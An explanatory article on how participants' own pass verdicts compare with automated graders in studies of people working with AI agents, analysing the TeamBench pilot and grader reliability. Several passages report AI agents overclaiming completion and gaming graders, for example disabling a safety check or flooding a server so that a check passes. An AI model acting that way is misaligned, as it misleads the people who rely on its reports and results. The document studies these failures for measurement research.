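# Self-reported versus independently graded task completion in studies of people working with AI

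## Two ways to decide whether a task was completed

Many studies of people working with artificial intelligence give each participant a task, such as repairing a program or analysing a data set, and count how many participants complete it. Researchers can decide whether a task was completed by asking the participant, or by saving the work and running a fixed set of automatic checks on it afterwards. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same piece of work, so a study's findings can depend on which one the researchers used.

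In a hypothetical session, a shop's data pipeline has started to lose rows. The pipeline is a program that collects each day's orders and writes them into a sales table. The participant has to get it repaired with the help of two AI agents, language models that can read files and use software tools on their own. There are ten written requirements. For example, every valid order must appear in the table exactly once, and any order too garbled to process must go into a separate file for staff to correct by hand. One agent writes a plan and the other edits the program. The missing rows come back, and the second agent reports that the pipeline is fixed. The participant scrolls through the table, sees nothing wrong and clicks "pass".

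A week later, a researcher runs a script on the files from that session, and nine of its ten checks pass. The tenth feeds a garbled order into the pipeline and tests whether it ends up in the separate file. This check fails because the repaired program throws garbled orders away, and the separate file doesn't exist.

The participant's click is a *self-attestation*, a pass or fail verdict on the work from a participant in the task rather than an outside grader. The script is a *deterministic grader*, which runs fixed checks and gives the same result each time for the same files and environment. The researcher ran it on a *snapshot*, the saved copy of the participant's files from the end of the session. A *replay*, or re-grading, means restoring a snapshot in a fresh workspace after the session and running the grader on it.

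Researchers can report the grader's output as a *binary pass*, which requires every check to succeed, or as a *partial score*, the fraction of checks that succeed. The pipeline session fails on the binary measure but has a partial score of 9/10. Only the partial score distinguishes this participant from one who broke the pipeline completely. However, it doesn't show whether the failed check was minor or tested the problem the shop wanted repaired.

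Only the binary pass is directly comparable with a participant's verdict, because the verdict is also all or nothing. A mean partial score does not measure the share of participants who judged correctly. If every participant in a study clicks "pass" and every session scores 0.9, the mean is 0.9, but none of the participants was right.

### Three claims inside the word "done"

When the agent in the example reports that the pipeline is fixed, a reader can take the message to mean that somebody carried out the necessary steps, that the result meets the requirements, or that the result is good enough to use. All three are usually true together, so people rarely distinguish them.

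The claim about steps is the hardest to check from finished work, because files seldom show whether anybody ran the tests or read the requirements to the end. A participant who did the work personally may know, but a one-word verdict does not record which steps were done. To check it, researchers need a log of the session. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used such logs to study AI agents on tasks that required reading files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Most of these runs (59 to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Such a report is an *overclaim*: an AI agent's report of work or success that the record of its actions or the final state contradicts. The skipped reading also affected the results, since overclaiming runs more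 often missed defects planted by the researchers than runs that touched every file did.

A deterministic grader is built to decide whether a result meets the requirements, but it can only catch failures that its checks cover. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to update a particular pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a shared project. The agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work somewhere else. A grader consisting of those 225 tests would have given the work a perfect score. In another case from the same paper, two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its program skipped a required step whenever a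 database key already consisted of several columns, a case nobody had tested.

A pass from a grader means that the work satisfies the grader's checks. A participant's verdict could cover more, because a person can read a requirement that nobody turned into a check and look for it in the work, though in practice they may not.

Whether work is fit for use is a separate question from whether it meets the requirements. The shop's pipeline could satisfy all ten requirements and still take eleven hours to run, because no requirement covered speed. It could also fail the check on garbled orders and still serve a shop that receives two such orders a year. A grading script measures fitness for use only if its checks include the conditions of use. A participant can weigh those conditions, and some people who click "pass" on failing work may mean that they would be happy to use it. That is a defensible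 opinion, but the grader tests whether the work meets the requirements.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they choose the task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on how AI access affects people's performance. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether the laboratory tasks resembled real attacks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A better grader would not remove that worry, because it would only establish more reliably whether participants had completed the task they were given.

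### Whose work the verdict is about

In self-attestation, a person involved in the task judges whether it was completed. The term can mislead because that person may have done all of the work or none of it.

People who judge their own work know what they tried and what they skipped, but they rely on their own reading of the requirements, so someone who never noticed the requirement about garbled orders won't notice that the result fails to meet it. Someone judging a teammate's work can read the requirements afresh, but has to reconstruct what happened from files and messages. If the teammate is an AI agent, the most convenient evidence is the agent's own account, which *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* concluded is not a reliable proxy for what the agent actually did.

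Judgments of completion therefore depend a good deal on how much of the work the judge can see. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests this with a simple placement task. An AI Worker puts patterned pieces on a board, following instructions from a Helper. Participants take the Helper's perspective and read the exchange up to the Worker's message about its latest move. They then rate, from 0 to 100, how confident the Worker sounds and how likely it is that the Worker placed the intended piece. In most conditions they can see the target pattern but not the board, so they judge the placement from the message alone. One condition reveals the board. Using two ratings separates the impression a message makes from the belief that the work is right, which an ordinary pass or fail button cannot do.

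### Roles and settings in TeamBench

The direct evidence on how people's verdicts compare with a grader's comes from TeamBench, a benchmark released in May 2026 by Yubin Kim, Chanwoo Park and colleagues at MIT, Google and elsewhere. It mainly tests whether teams of AI agents do better than single agents on software, data and incident-response tasks. It splits each task among three roles and enforces the split by putting each role in a separate container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds only the files that role may use.

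| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads the working files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edits the working files | No | Yes | No |
| Runs commands | No | Yes | No |
| Writes the verdict | No | No | Yes |

The Planner reads the full requirements and sends a plan to the Executor, who otherwise has only a short brief. The Executor edits the files and runs the tests. The Verifier compares the result with the full requirements and writes the verdict. In the pipeline example, the rule about garbled orders might appear only in the full requirements. If the Planner leaves it out of the plan, the Executor won't have it, and only the Verifier can still catch the omission.

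Under these permissions, the Verifier can inspect the files and the Executor's test logs but cannot run the program, so the Verifier has to catch errors by reading. The grader runs the program. This difference could explain part of any disagreement between the two, even without carelessness or overconfidence.

The benchmark's authors also ran a pilot with people, which comprised 40 completed sessions by 18 participants on 21 tasks. It had three settings:

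- In Solo (12 sessions), one person works alone with full access to everything.
- In Hybrid (17 sessions), one person works with two AI agents. The agents act as Planner and Executor, and the person acts as Verifier.
- In Team (11 sessions), three people take the three roles.

The pilot's platform stored no verdict for Solo sessions, so every human verdict in the data comes from a Verifier judging the work of either two AI agents or two other people. The pilot therefore offers evidence about how readily people approve others' work, but not about how accurately they judge work they did alone, which is what many readers would expect "self-reported completion" to mean. It cannot show whether programmers overrate their own AI-assisted code.

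### Why researchers ask participants, and what depends on the answer

A self-report is attractive because it takes only one click. A deterministic grader requires an expert's time for every new task, since somebody has to turn the requirements into checks and make sure the checks accept correct solutions. The self-report is also available as soon as the session ends, whereas a replay needs a complete snapshot and a working copy of the original environment. For a lot of work, no grader exists. A script can test whether a pipeline loses rows, but it is little help in deciding whether a legal memo is persuasive or a lesson plan suits a class.

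A better reason to collect participants' verdicts is that they record what participants believed. Researchers studying whether people trust AI work too readily need that information and can't get it by checking the files. Problems arise when researchers use those beliefs to measure the work itself.

This can matter most in *uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much AI access changes what people can do, usually by comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 such studies with their interviewees, and seven aimed at least in part to evaluate whether AI could help an attacker, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Companies and governments increasingly use such results to decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. If participants judge for themselves whether they completed a task, anything that makes them more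 likely to feel finished will be counted as an increase in what they can do.

Randomly assigning people to the two groups does not fix this, because participants know whether they are using an AI system, and their expectations of it can affect what they do. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested a partial remedy, which is to hide the group assignment from whoever assesses the outcomes. This can't be done with self-attestation, because participants assess their own outcomes.

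Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by testing the AI system without people. *ChatBench* took 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, and compared the accuracy of two models answering alone with the accuracy of people who answered in conversation with them. The models' accuracy alone did not predict the joint accuracy. *ChatBench* could mark its participants against an existing answer key, but for a task such as repairing a pipeline, somebody has to write a grader first.

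Developers compare their AI systems against human baselines, which are the scores people achieve on a benchmark. The comparison is fair only if the same rule for completion applies to both. TeamBench uses the same grading scripts for people and agents. If it had counted participants' own verdicts instead, people would have looked far more capable than the agents, because participants in the pilot reported many more passes than the grader confirmed.

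Outside research there is usually no replay. Someone reads the agent's report, glances at the result and decides whether to go ahead, and that decision is often the last check on the work. The shop in the invented session would have put its pipeline back into service on the day of the click, and garbled orders would have disappeared every night until a customer called to ask about one.

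## What participants attested and what the grader found

TeamBench's human pilot stored a verdict for 28 of its 40 sessions, and 27 of those verdicts were "pass". When Kim and colleagues later ran the grading scripts on the saved files from the same 28 sessions, only 4 passed every check.

The small sample alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The difference is still hard to interpret, because the pilot was loosely controlled and replaying a passing session could itself make it fail.

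### How the sessions came about

Participants signed in to a website with their institution and main area of expertise, picked a task from a list, chose whether to work alone or in a team, and took a role. The site then gave them the same files and permissions that an AI agent in that role would get.

Participants chose their own tasks and settings. Someone confident about a task could do it alone, and a group that wanted a challenge could pick a hard one. Any difference between the settings could therefore come from who chose them and which tasks they picked.

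Kim and colleagues counted a session only if it reached the final stage, the participant filled in a survey about their role, and the name and email address looked real rather than like a developer's test account. These are sensible ways to remove junk, but requiring a finished session also excludes any Verifier who saw that the work was failing and closed the browser. If that happened often, the share of pass verdicts among the 40 counted sessions overstates how readily participants approved work.

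The same people also took part in multiple sessions. Six people did the 12 Solo sessions, ten did the 17 Hybrid sessions, and nine filled the 33 places in the 11 three-person Team sessions. These counts add up to more than the pilot's 18 participants because some people worked in more than one setting.

Kim and colleagues planned to use 20 target tasks, chosen to spread across the benchmark's categories. Thirteen had at least one session, and the pilot's other eight tasks came from outside that list. A copy of TeamBench's project site from 12 May 2026 has the same totals and no newer human data.

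### Verdicts, passes and partial scores

The percentages in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, which follow from the counts.

| | Solo | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| People | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Different tasks | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Attested as passing | No verdict stored | 16 of 17 (73–99%) | 11 of 11 (74–100%) |
| Binary pass | 1 of 12 (1–35%) | 4 of 17 (10–47%) | 0 of 11 (0–26%) |
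| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Median partial score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Highest partial score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. Wilson's method includes every rate *r* whose distance from the observed share *p* is at most 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of sessions. For 11 passes out of 11, the lower limit is 11/(11 + 1.96²), or 74%. The usual textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), doesn't work here because *p* is 1 and the square root is zero. The interval then has no width, which would imply that every future Verifier is certain to click "pass".

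In both settings with verdicts, the interval for attested passes lies entirely above the interval for binary passes. The direction of the difference is therefore clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few sessions.

The intervals are still too narrow, because the calculation treats every session as independent. A person who approves one piece of failing work may well approve the next. Suppose three people had shared the Verifier role across all 11 Team sessions and each always clicked "pass". The data would then amount to only three observations, and the interval for 3 of 3 runs from 44% to 100%. The published counts give the number of people in each setting but not in each role, which is not enough to calculate the right correction.

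Low binary pass rates are normal on this benchmark. In May 2026, a team of Claude Opus 4.7 agents had the highest pass rate of the 13 AI models on TeamBench's leaderboard, at 37.8% on 90 tasks. Those agents worked on a different mix of tasks from the people in the pilot, so the figures can't be used to rank people against AI. Still, the low AI pass rates make the 5 passes in 40 human sessions less surprising than the 27 pass verdicts out of 28.

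Because the participants' verdicts hardly vary, they also contain almost no information about which sessions went well. An automatic "pass" on every session would have matched all but one verdict. Testing whether Verifiers can tell good work from bad would require a reasonable number of both rejections and passing sessions, but the pilot has one rejection and four passing sessions with a verdict.

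### How far the failing work was from passing

The medians in the table suggest that most of the failing work was close to passing. Based on these medians, Kim and colleagues conclude that Team sessions produced work of "near-completion quality".

That description is wrong for about half of the Team sessions. The median score was 0.83, but a group of very low scores pulled the mean down to 0.60. The eleven scores add up to about 6.6. Kim and colleagues report that four sessions scored at least 0.86 and that the best scored 0.94, so those four contribute at least 3.5. The fifth- and sixth-highest scores were at least 0.83 each, adding roughly 1.7. That leaves about 1.4 for the five lowest sessions, an average of less than 0.3 each.

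The Verifiers approved all five. It seems unlikely that they noticed a minor defect and decided the work was good enough anyway, unless something in the replay made many checks fail at once.

The same calculation gives a milder result for Hybrid. Four sessions passed every check and at least five more scored 0.86 or above, so the eight lowest sessions averaged at most about 0.65. Many people in that setting approved work that met all but a few of its requirements.

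### Passes that the replay may have missed

Kim and colleagues treat the binary counts as lower bounds. Some of the grading scripts run tests with pytest, a standard Python testing tool, inside a container built for the task, and the offline replay could not fully reproduce that environment. A session might therefore have failed this step in the replay even though the same files would have passed in the original container. Kim and colleagues use partial scores as their main measure because one false failure turns a binary pass into a fail but lowers a partial score only slightly.

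The gap between participants' verdicts and the grader's remains even if the replay caused every near miss. Kim and colleagues describe several Team sessions with scores of 0.86 to 0.88 as one failing test away from a binary pass. If all four Team sessions at 0.86 or above count as passes, the grader's total is 4 of 11, compared with 11 passes attested by participants. The interval for 4 of 11 runs from 15% to 65%, still below the interval for participants' verdicts.

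The assumption could also cover the median Team session, which may have been a single check short, since passing six checks out of seven gives a score of 0.86 and five out of six gives 0.83. Counting every session at 0.83 or above as a pass gives six or seven passes out of 11, because the mean is too low for there to be more. Even under this very generous rule, at least four approved sessions fail.

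The Hybrid result depends more on how near misses are treated. Because the median is 0.86, at least nine of the 17 Hybrid sessions scored that much or more, so the generous rule changes the comparison from 16 against 4 to 16 against at least 9. The exact number can't be determined from the mean and median, and Kim and colleagues give the count at 0.86 or above only for Team. A sceptic could reasonably argue that much of the Hybrid difference comes from sessions that might have passed in a faithful replay.

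However, there is no good reason to believe the replay caused all the near misses, since a participant can also miss a single real requirement, as in the pipeline example. The generous counts are useful for checking whether the difference remains, but they probably overstate how much work was complete.

Kim and colleagues also give two different totals for Team. Their results table lists 11 sessions, and they write that all 40 sessions in the pilot re-graded cleanly. But a note under the table gives the binary result as 0 of 10, and in the discussion below it they write that Verifiers accepted 10 of 10 failing submissions. They also mention seven Team tasks there, but list eight in the table of sessions and participants. Perhaps they wrote these passages when they had ten sessions on seven tasks, then added an eleventh session on an eighth task without updating the text. The discrepancy makes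 little practical difference, since using 0 of 10 instead of 0 of 11 raises the upper limit for the binary pass rate from 26% to 28%.

### Why the settings are not comparable

In the pilot, verdicts and grades differed more in Team, where people judged the work of other people and no AI took part. The results therefore do not support the idea that working with AI makes people overstate what they have achieved.

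The results don't show that AI help reduces overstatement either. When almost every verdict is "pass", the difference between attested and confirmed passes depends almost entirely on how much of the work fails. Hybrid and Team verdicts were nearly identical, with one rejection among 28. The two settings differed in their binary passes, all four of which were in Hybrid. If those passes had fallen at random among the 28 sessions, all four would have landed in Hybrid about 12% of the time, so the difference between the settings could easily be chance.

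The gap could also come from the tasks. Kim and colleagues rate five of the seven Team tasks they discuss as hard or expert level. One of the target tasks in that setting is a workflow in which the whole team may run no more than 20 commands. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tried the same task with teams of three AI agents. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When they could see the running count, they still exceeded it in four of five runs. Heng's runs involved no people, and a human team might manage the limit better. But they show how a task can make failure likely by setting a shared limit that no single member is responsible for. A setting with more tasks of this kind will have fewer passes, and so a larger gap, even if its Verifiers are just as careful.

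Each setting covered five of the 20 target tasks, with little overlap. Solo and Team shared two, which involved code review and integration testing, and Hybrid shared none with either. Hybrid's target tasks included a bug in the scientific computing library SciPy and an analysis of survey data, while Team's included a data pipeline and an exercise in spotting misinformation. Some tasks outside the target list appeared in more than one setting, but the published results are totals for each setting, so readers can't compare scores on the same task across settings.

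*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents as coworkers in an organization. Its researchers graded people on the same eight tasks alone and with an AI assistant, so neither condition could look better merely because its tasks were easier. The TeamBench pilot didn't match tasks this way, so a difference between the two conditions in *CoworkerBench* would be easier to interpret than the pilot's difference between Solo and Hybrid. However, the *CoworkerBench* assistant couldn't open spreadsheets or documents, so the researchers treat the scores of people who used it as a floor for what people could do with better help.

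Solo and Hybrid had almost the same mean partial score, 0.80 and 0.79. The tasks weren't matched, so these scores don't show whether AI help affected the quality of the work. The AI agents might have made hard tasks as manageable as easier ones, or they might have added nothing.

The missing Solo verdicts can't be reliably inferred from the other settings, because doing the work themselves might have made Solo participants more aware of what still didn't work, or more attached to their own solution.

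### What remains under the pilot's own rules

Kim and colleagues set rules for analysing the human data before they reopened the data set. These rules are stricter than the standards used in their results table, and applying them eliminates most of the table's apparent findings.

A Hybrid session is eligible for outcome comparisons only if it lasted at least five minutes and the participant reported a low rate of overriding the grader (1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 5). Of the 17 sessions, nine took less than three minutes, five took between three and ten, and three took ten or more. The published time bands don't show how many of the five sessions in the middle band reached five minutes, so between three and eight sessions meet the time limit. Eight sessions meet the rule on overriding, but they may not be the same ones.

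Thus, anywhere from zero to eight Hybrid sessions could satisfy both conditions, and they might include all four binary passes or none. Because the table's Hybrid column includes all 17 sessions, the published figures do not show whether the difference between verdicts and grades is larger or smaller among the eligible ones.

Whether to apply this filter depends on the question. It makes sense to leave out people who barely tried when comparing the abilities of people and AI agents. But if the aim is to find out how often people approve failing work, the filter could remove much of the behaviour being studied, since hurried participants who approve everything are one source of false passes. Kim and colleagues rightly keep the excluded sessions in their descriptive results. A study designed to estimate the attestation gap would do better to report it both with and without the filter.

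They report a pass rate for a task only if it has at least ten participant-sessions in the relevant setting, and a combined rate only if at least eight tasks meet this condition. The pilot falls far short of these minimums. Hybrid had 17 sessions on 11 tasks, so no task could have had more than seven. The maximum was three for Solo and four for Team, by the same reasoning. If each of the three people in a Team session counts separately, at most one Team task could reach ten.

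No setting can have eight qualifying tasks, so under this rule none of the binary pass rates in the table should appear as a combined result. No total from these 40 sessions could follow the rule, though Kim and colleagues write as though their reported totals did. Their other description of the pilot, as a "directional confirmation" of a pattern they had seen in AI agents, is more accurate.

A few clear cases are still enough to show that participants can approve work that fails a grader, and the five lowest-scoring Team sessions are probably such cases. That is a good reason to run the grader on tasks like these, rather than treat a Verifier's click alone as proof of completion. Estimating how often people make this mistake, or whether AI help makes it more common, would take a much larger sample and a fairer comparison.

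For the full study, Kim and colleagues aim to collect ten eligible sessions in each setting on each of the 20 tasks, or 600 sessions in total. Results for individual tasks would still be imprecise. If five of the ten sessions passed, the interval would run from 24% to 76%. Each setting would have 200 sessions, so its overall interval would extend at most about seven points either side of the estimate, or somewhat more if the same people again took part many times. The platform would also have to start storing Solo verdicts.

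## How saved work is re-graded, and where the grader can be wrong

A replay runs a script on saved files, so its result depends on which files the researchers saved, the environment they rebuilt to run them in, and what the checks require. A mistake in any of these can make a participant's correct report of a "pass" look like an error.

### From saved files to a grade

The snapshot has to include everything the result depends on, which is often more than the files the participant edited. In the pipeline example, an agent might have installed a library, or created the folder for garbled orders somewhere outside the project. If the snapshot missed either one, the repaired pipeline would work during the session but fail in the replay, even with the same code.

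Researchers next restore the files in a fresh workspace, so that leftovers from one session can't affect another. TeamBench's replay writes each session's files into a new temporary folder. It also tries to restore supporting files from outside the main working folder, but doesn't guarantee it, so a check could fail because one of them is missing.

Some researchers deliberately restore less. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) grade software repairs by AI agents by taking only the patch (the list of changes to the code) and applying it to a clean copy of the project in the benchmark's official container. Every repair then runs in the same environment, and nothing else the agent did to its workspace can affect the grade. This method would fail a repair that relied on a newly installed library, which is fair only if the task ruled out new libraries.

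The grader must also compare the work with the right answers. TeamBench generates each version of a task from a seed, a number that fixes details such as field names, configuration values and the location of a bug. The replay uses the expected outputs for seed 0. If a participant had worked on a version with another seed, the grader would compare their work with the answers to a different problem. Correct work could then fail many checks at once and look careless.

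Differences in software can then affect the script's checks. A newer version of a library may format dates differently, or a test may need a program that exists only in the original container, as with the pytest step in TeamBench's pilot. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. Its sample was 122 code changes that a company's developers had made with an AI assistant, all of which had already passed the company's automated tests and been merged into its shared code. Crashes, timeouts and other infrastructure faults prevented a complete grade for 41 changes. Of the remaining 81, nine failed at least one grader.

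Paltenghi and Chandra found no defective code among those nine. Four failed because the tests needed software or devices that the grading environment lacked. Three failed because the AI model that collected test commands from the chat log found none or named a test that didn't exist. The last two changes had deleted the only test file, and the grader scored the absence of tests as a failure. An 11% failure rate on accepted work is high, but it probably doesn't apply to TeamBench, whose graders are scripts made for each task rather than commands recovered from a conversation.

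Some tests give different results on the same files, for example because they depend on timing, so a grader that includes them is not strictly deterministic. Suppose each of ten tests independently fails by chance in 5% of runs. A correct solution would then fail the binary measure, which requires all ten to pass, about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Ma and colleagues deal with this by retrying failed tests a limited number of times. Retries can pass correct work that failed at first, but they can also pass faulty work whose bug appears only sometimes. If a bug makes a program fail half its runs, the program has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three runs.

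A stricter approach is to require many passes in a row. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, a tool that compares AI repairs with human ones. Its creators ran each version 20 times and recorded a difference only when one version passed every run and the other failed at least once. A version with a bug that appears in half of all runs would pass all 20 about once in a million attempts.

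Finally, the script computes the binary pass and the partial score. The partial score depends on how the grader's author divided the work into checks. For example, a grader might have ten checks, one of which runs a suite of 30 tests. If a missing library stops the suite from starting and the other nine checks pass, the score is 9/10. If the author had counted each of the 30 tests as a separate check, the same fault would give 9/39, or 0.23.

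A run may also fail because of a missing or invalid file rather than a fault in the work. By default, TeamBench's grader fails any AI run that doesn't end with a valid attestation file, which holds the verdict. Several leading models often left it out, even when their work passed every other check. On the leaderboard, Kim and colleagues therefore count a run as a pass if its only failures concern this file, and they publish both the original and adjusted results.

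That exception makes sense when the aim is to measure the quality of the work. In a study of whether teams follow a sign-off procedure, the missing file would itself count as a failure. It also matters for people, because the pilot's platform wrote no verdict for Solo sessions. A grader that required the file would have failed all twelve, however good the work was.

### A repeatable grade can still be wrong

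A deterministic grader gives the same result every time it checks the same work, but that result can be wrong. If the expected sales table contains a mistake, the grader will reject every correct pipeline.

Repeatability makes such mistakes easier to correct, because researchers can fix the grader and run it on the same snapshots. One task in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in less common languages, asked for a patch that would let a program accept descriptions in an additional text format. Three AI patches did this but failed because the tests also required the program to convert descriptions in the old format, which the instructions hadn't asked for. All three passed after the researchers repaired the tests. In another task, the repaired tests failed a patch on exactly the five places it had left unfixed.

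A grader can be too strict, which means that it fails correct work, or too lenient, which means that it passes faulty work. Let *A* be the share of sessions attested as passing and *T* the share whose work really meets the requirements. Let *s* be the share of sessions with correct work that the grader fails, and *l* the share with faulty work that it passes. The grader's pass rate is then *T* − *s* + *l*, and the attestation gap it produces is

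*A* − (*T* − *s* + *l*) = (*A* − *T*) + *s* − *l*.

A grader that is too strict widens the measured gap between self-reported and graded completion, and one that is too lenient narrows it. Suppose 20 participants all click "pass" and ten of them are right, so the true gap is 50 percentage points. A grader that fails three of the ten correct solutions gives a gap of 65 points. One that passes four of the ten faulty solutions gives 30 points. A grader that makes both mistakes gives 45 points, which is close to the true gap even though seven of its 20 grades are wrong.

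In TeamBench's pilot, an overly strict grader could have changed the gap between approvals and passes much more than a lenient one. Only four of the 28 sessions with a verdict passed the grader, so it could have wrongly passed at most four. At least 23 approved sessions failed, and an overly strict check or a faulty replay could have caused any of those failures.

### Tests that reject correct work

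The best evidence on strict graders comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Its hidden tests usually come from the change that fixed the bug, so they can require details of that fix that aren't in the bug report.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The bug report asked for a fix to a date selector that crashed when someone submitted a very large year, but the test required the program to return the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the selector already did for other invalid dates. That repair would stop the crash but fail the test, and a participant who approved it would be right.

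Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. This flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set that people had already screened for this problem, and 35% of the 731 public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro. On tasks where the correct label was already known, the two models together flagged 89% of those that human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

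To test whether the flags were meaningful, Aggarwal and Hu used an AI model to loosen the tests, then re-graded 2,186 saved patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Counting those patches as successes would raise leading agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

Some of those patches may be faulty, because looser tests can also let in incorrect work. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too. The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests were rejecting correct work, but 61% probably overstates how much.

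TeamBench could have the same problem. Most of its task templates come from bug reports in open-source projects. Some of its tasks are open-ended, with several valid solutions but fixed checks on the output. A participant who chose a valid solution that the grader's author hadn't thought of could fail a check.

### Tests that accept faulty work

Ma and colleagues looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 500 tasks, they produced a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the repaired code must do on every valid input. They then checked whether repairs that had passed the ordinary tests also met the specification.

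In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote out its own requirements in structured English before repairing the code, and 421 of its 500 repairs passed the tests. A second AI agent then searched for an input on which each accepted repair broke the formal specification. Ma and colleagues re-ran every claimed violation automatically and counted it only if the AI repair failed and the original human repair succeeded. They confirmed violations in 122 of the 421 accepted repairs, or 29.0%, which lowers the success rate from 84.2% to 59.8%. (Their main results table gives 57.2% for this setting, so the share may be slightly higher.)

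An agent without that extra step did no better. Almost a third of its accepted repairs failed the audit, which lowered its success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, where the human repairs change about ten times as many lines, the rate fell from 61.2% to 17.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger drop to tests that cover a smaller part of each change.

These figures could be too low, since failing to find a violation doesn't prove that a repair is correct. They could also be too high. Ma and colleagues could see the human repair when they built their specifications, so a specification may include a choice that the programmer happened to make. In one scikit-learn task, the public report proposed capping a threshold at one, while the human repair set it to infinity. The specification and the hidden tests both require infinity, so anyone who followed the report would fail both.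 Ma and colleagues document a few tasks whose specifications had to include details missing from the public report.

Even experts often can't tell whether a difference from the human repair is a mistake. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 AI repairs that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the human version. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and were unsure about the other 51. The share of incorrect repairs among the 77 could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

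In those cases the tests missed mistakes, but an agent can also produce work that satisfies a check without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this "grader gaming" in a 2025 report on cheating in AI evaluations. In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a safety check in the code fail, but it disabled the check and passed. In a cybersecurity task, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down.

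CAISI found successful gaming in at least 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified logs and at least 4.8% of its logs on that set of cybersecurity tasks. These rates come from older models and are weak evidence of how often current models game tasks. CAISI counts such cases whether or not the model understood that it was breaking the rules, because the measurement is wrong either way. In a study with people, a participant could approve a gamed solution without noticing, so the participant's verdict and the grade would agree but both be wrong.

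Several agents in CAISI's logs edited the tests, but this kind of gaming never worked because the scoring system restored the original test files before grading. A replay needs the same step if the snapshot includes tests that a participant or an agent could change.

Work can also pass valid tests and still be unfit for use. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none of them, including the four that had passed, was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that those four would each need another 26 minutes of work on average.

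Only one of the four had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR's finding therefore mostly concerns requirements that the maintainers' tests were never meant to cover. The model is long outdated, and both projects had unusually high standards. But the same disagreement could arise in any study where the grader checks what a program does and the participant considers whether a colleague would accept it.

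### Checking the grader itself

The most basic test of a grader is to run it on a solution known to be correct. If the solution fails, the grader or its environment has a fault. Ideally, the solution comes from an expert who has read only the requirements, because someone who has seen the checks may write code to fit them.

TeamBench's audit applied a weaker version of this test to the 90 tasks on its leaderboard. It treated any past AI run as a known correct solution if the grader had passed it, and 58 tasks met the condition this way. This is partly circular, since the grader decides which work counts as correct. Meeting the condition shows that a pass is possible, but a grader that accepts only one of several valid solutions, or one that accepts faulty work, would also meet it.

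Researchers can check whether a grader is too lenient by breaking a correct solution on purpose. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than" or deleting the body of a function, and runs the grader on each altered version. The share of altered versions that fail is the *kill rate*. A perfect kill rate isn't always possible, because some changes don't affect what the code does.

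TeamBench's audit could apply mutation testing to only nine tasks, because the others had no saved passing workspace to alter. The kill rate is the share of deliberately altered programs that the grader rejects, so at the passing threshold of 0.5, half of them could still pass. Seven of the nine tasks were above that threshold, and four of those were above 0.7. One task, which people had worked on in the pilot's Solo setting, fell short at 0.42. The audit exempted a performance-tuning task, also used in the pilot, because its grader scores a finished output in a simulator and doesn't run the participant's code.

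Random changes are a limited test, because people and AI agents tend to make more plausible mistakes. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, provides two reference repairs for each task. Both fix the bug, but one breaks an additional written requirement, and a separate test has to catch it. In the shop's pipeline, that faulty repair would load every valid order but throw away the garbled ones. A grader that passed it would be missing the check that the participant in the example failed.

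Another useful test is to run the grader on work unrelated to the task. Paltenghi and Chandra did this with the 72 code changes that had passed both their graders. One grader ran test commands from the original session, with an AI agent adapting them to small differences in the code. The other used AI to check a list of specific behaviours.

| Code given to the graders | Passed test commands | Passed behaviour checks |
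|---|---|---|
| Original change | 100% | 100% |
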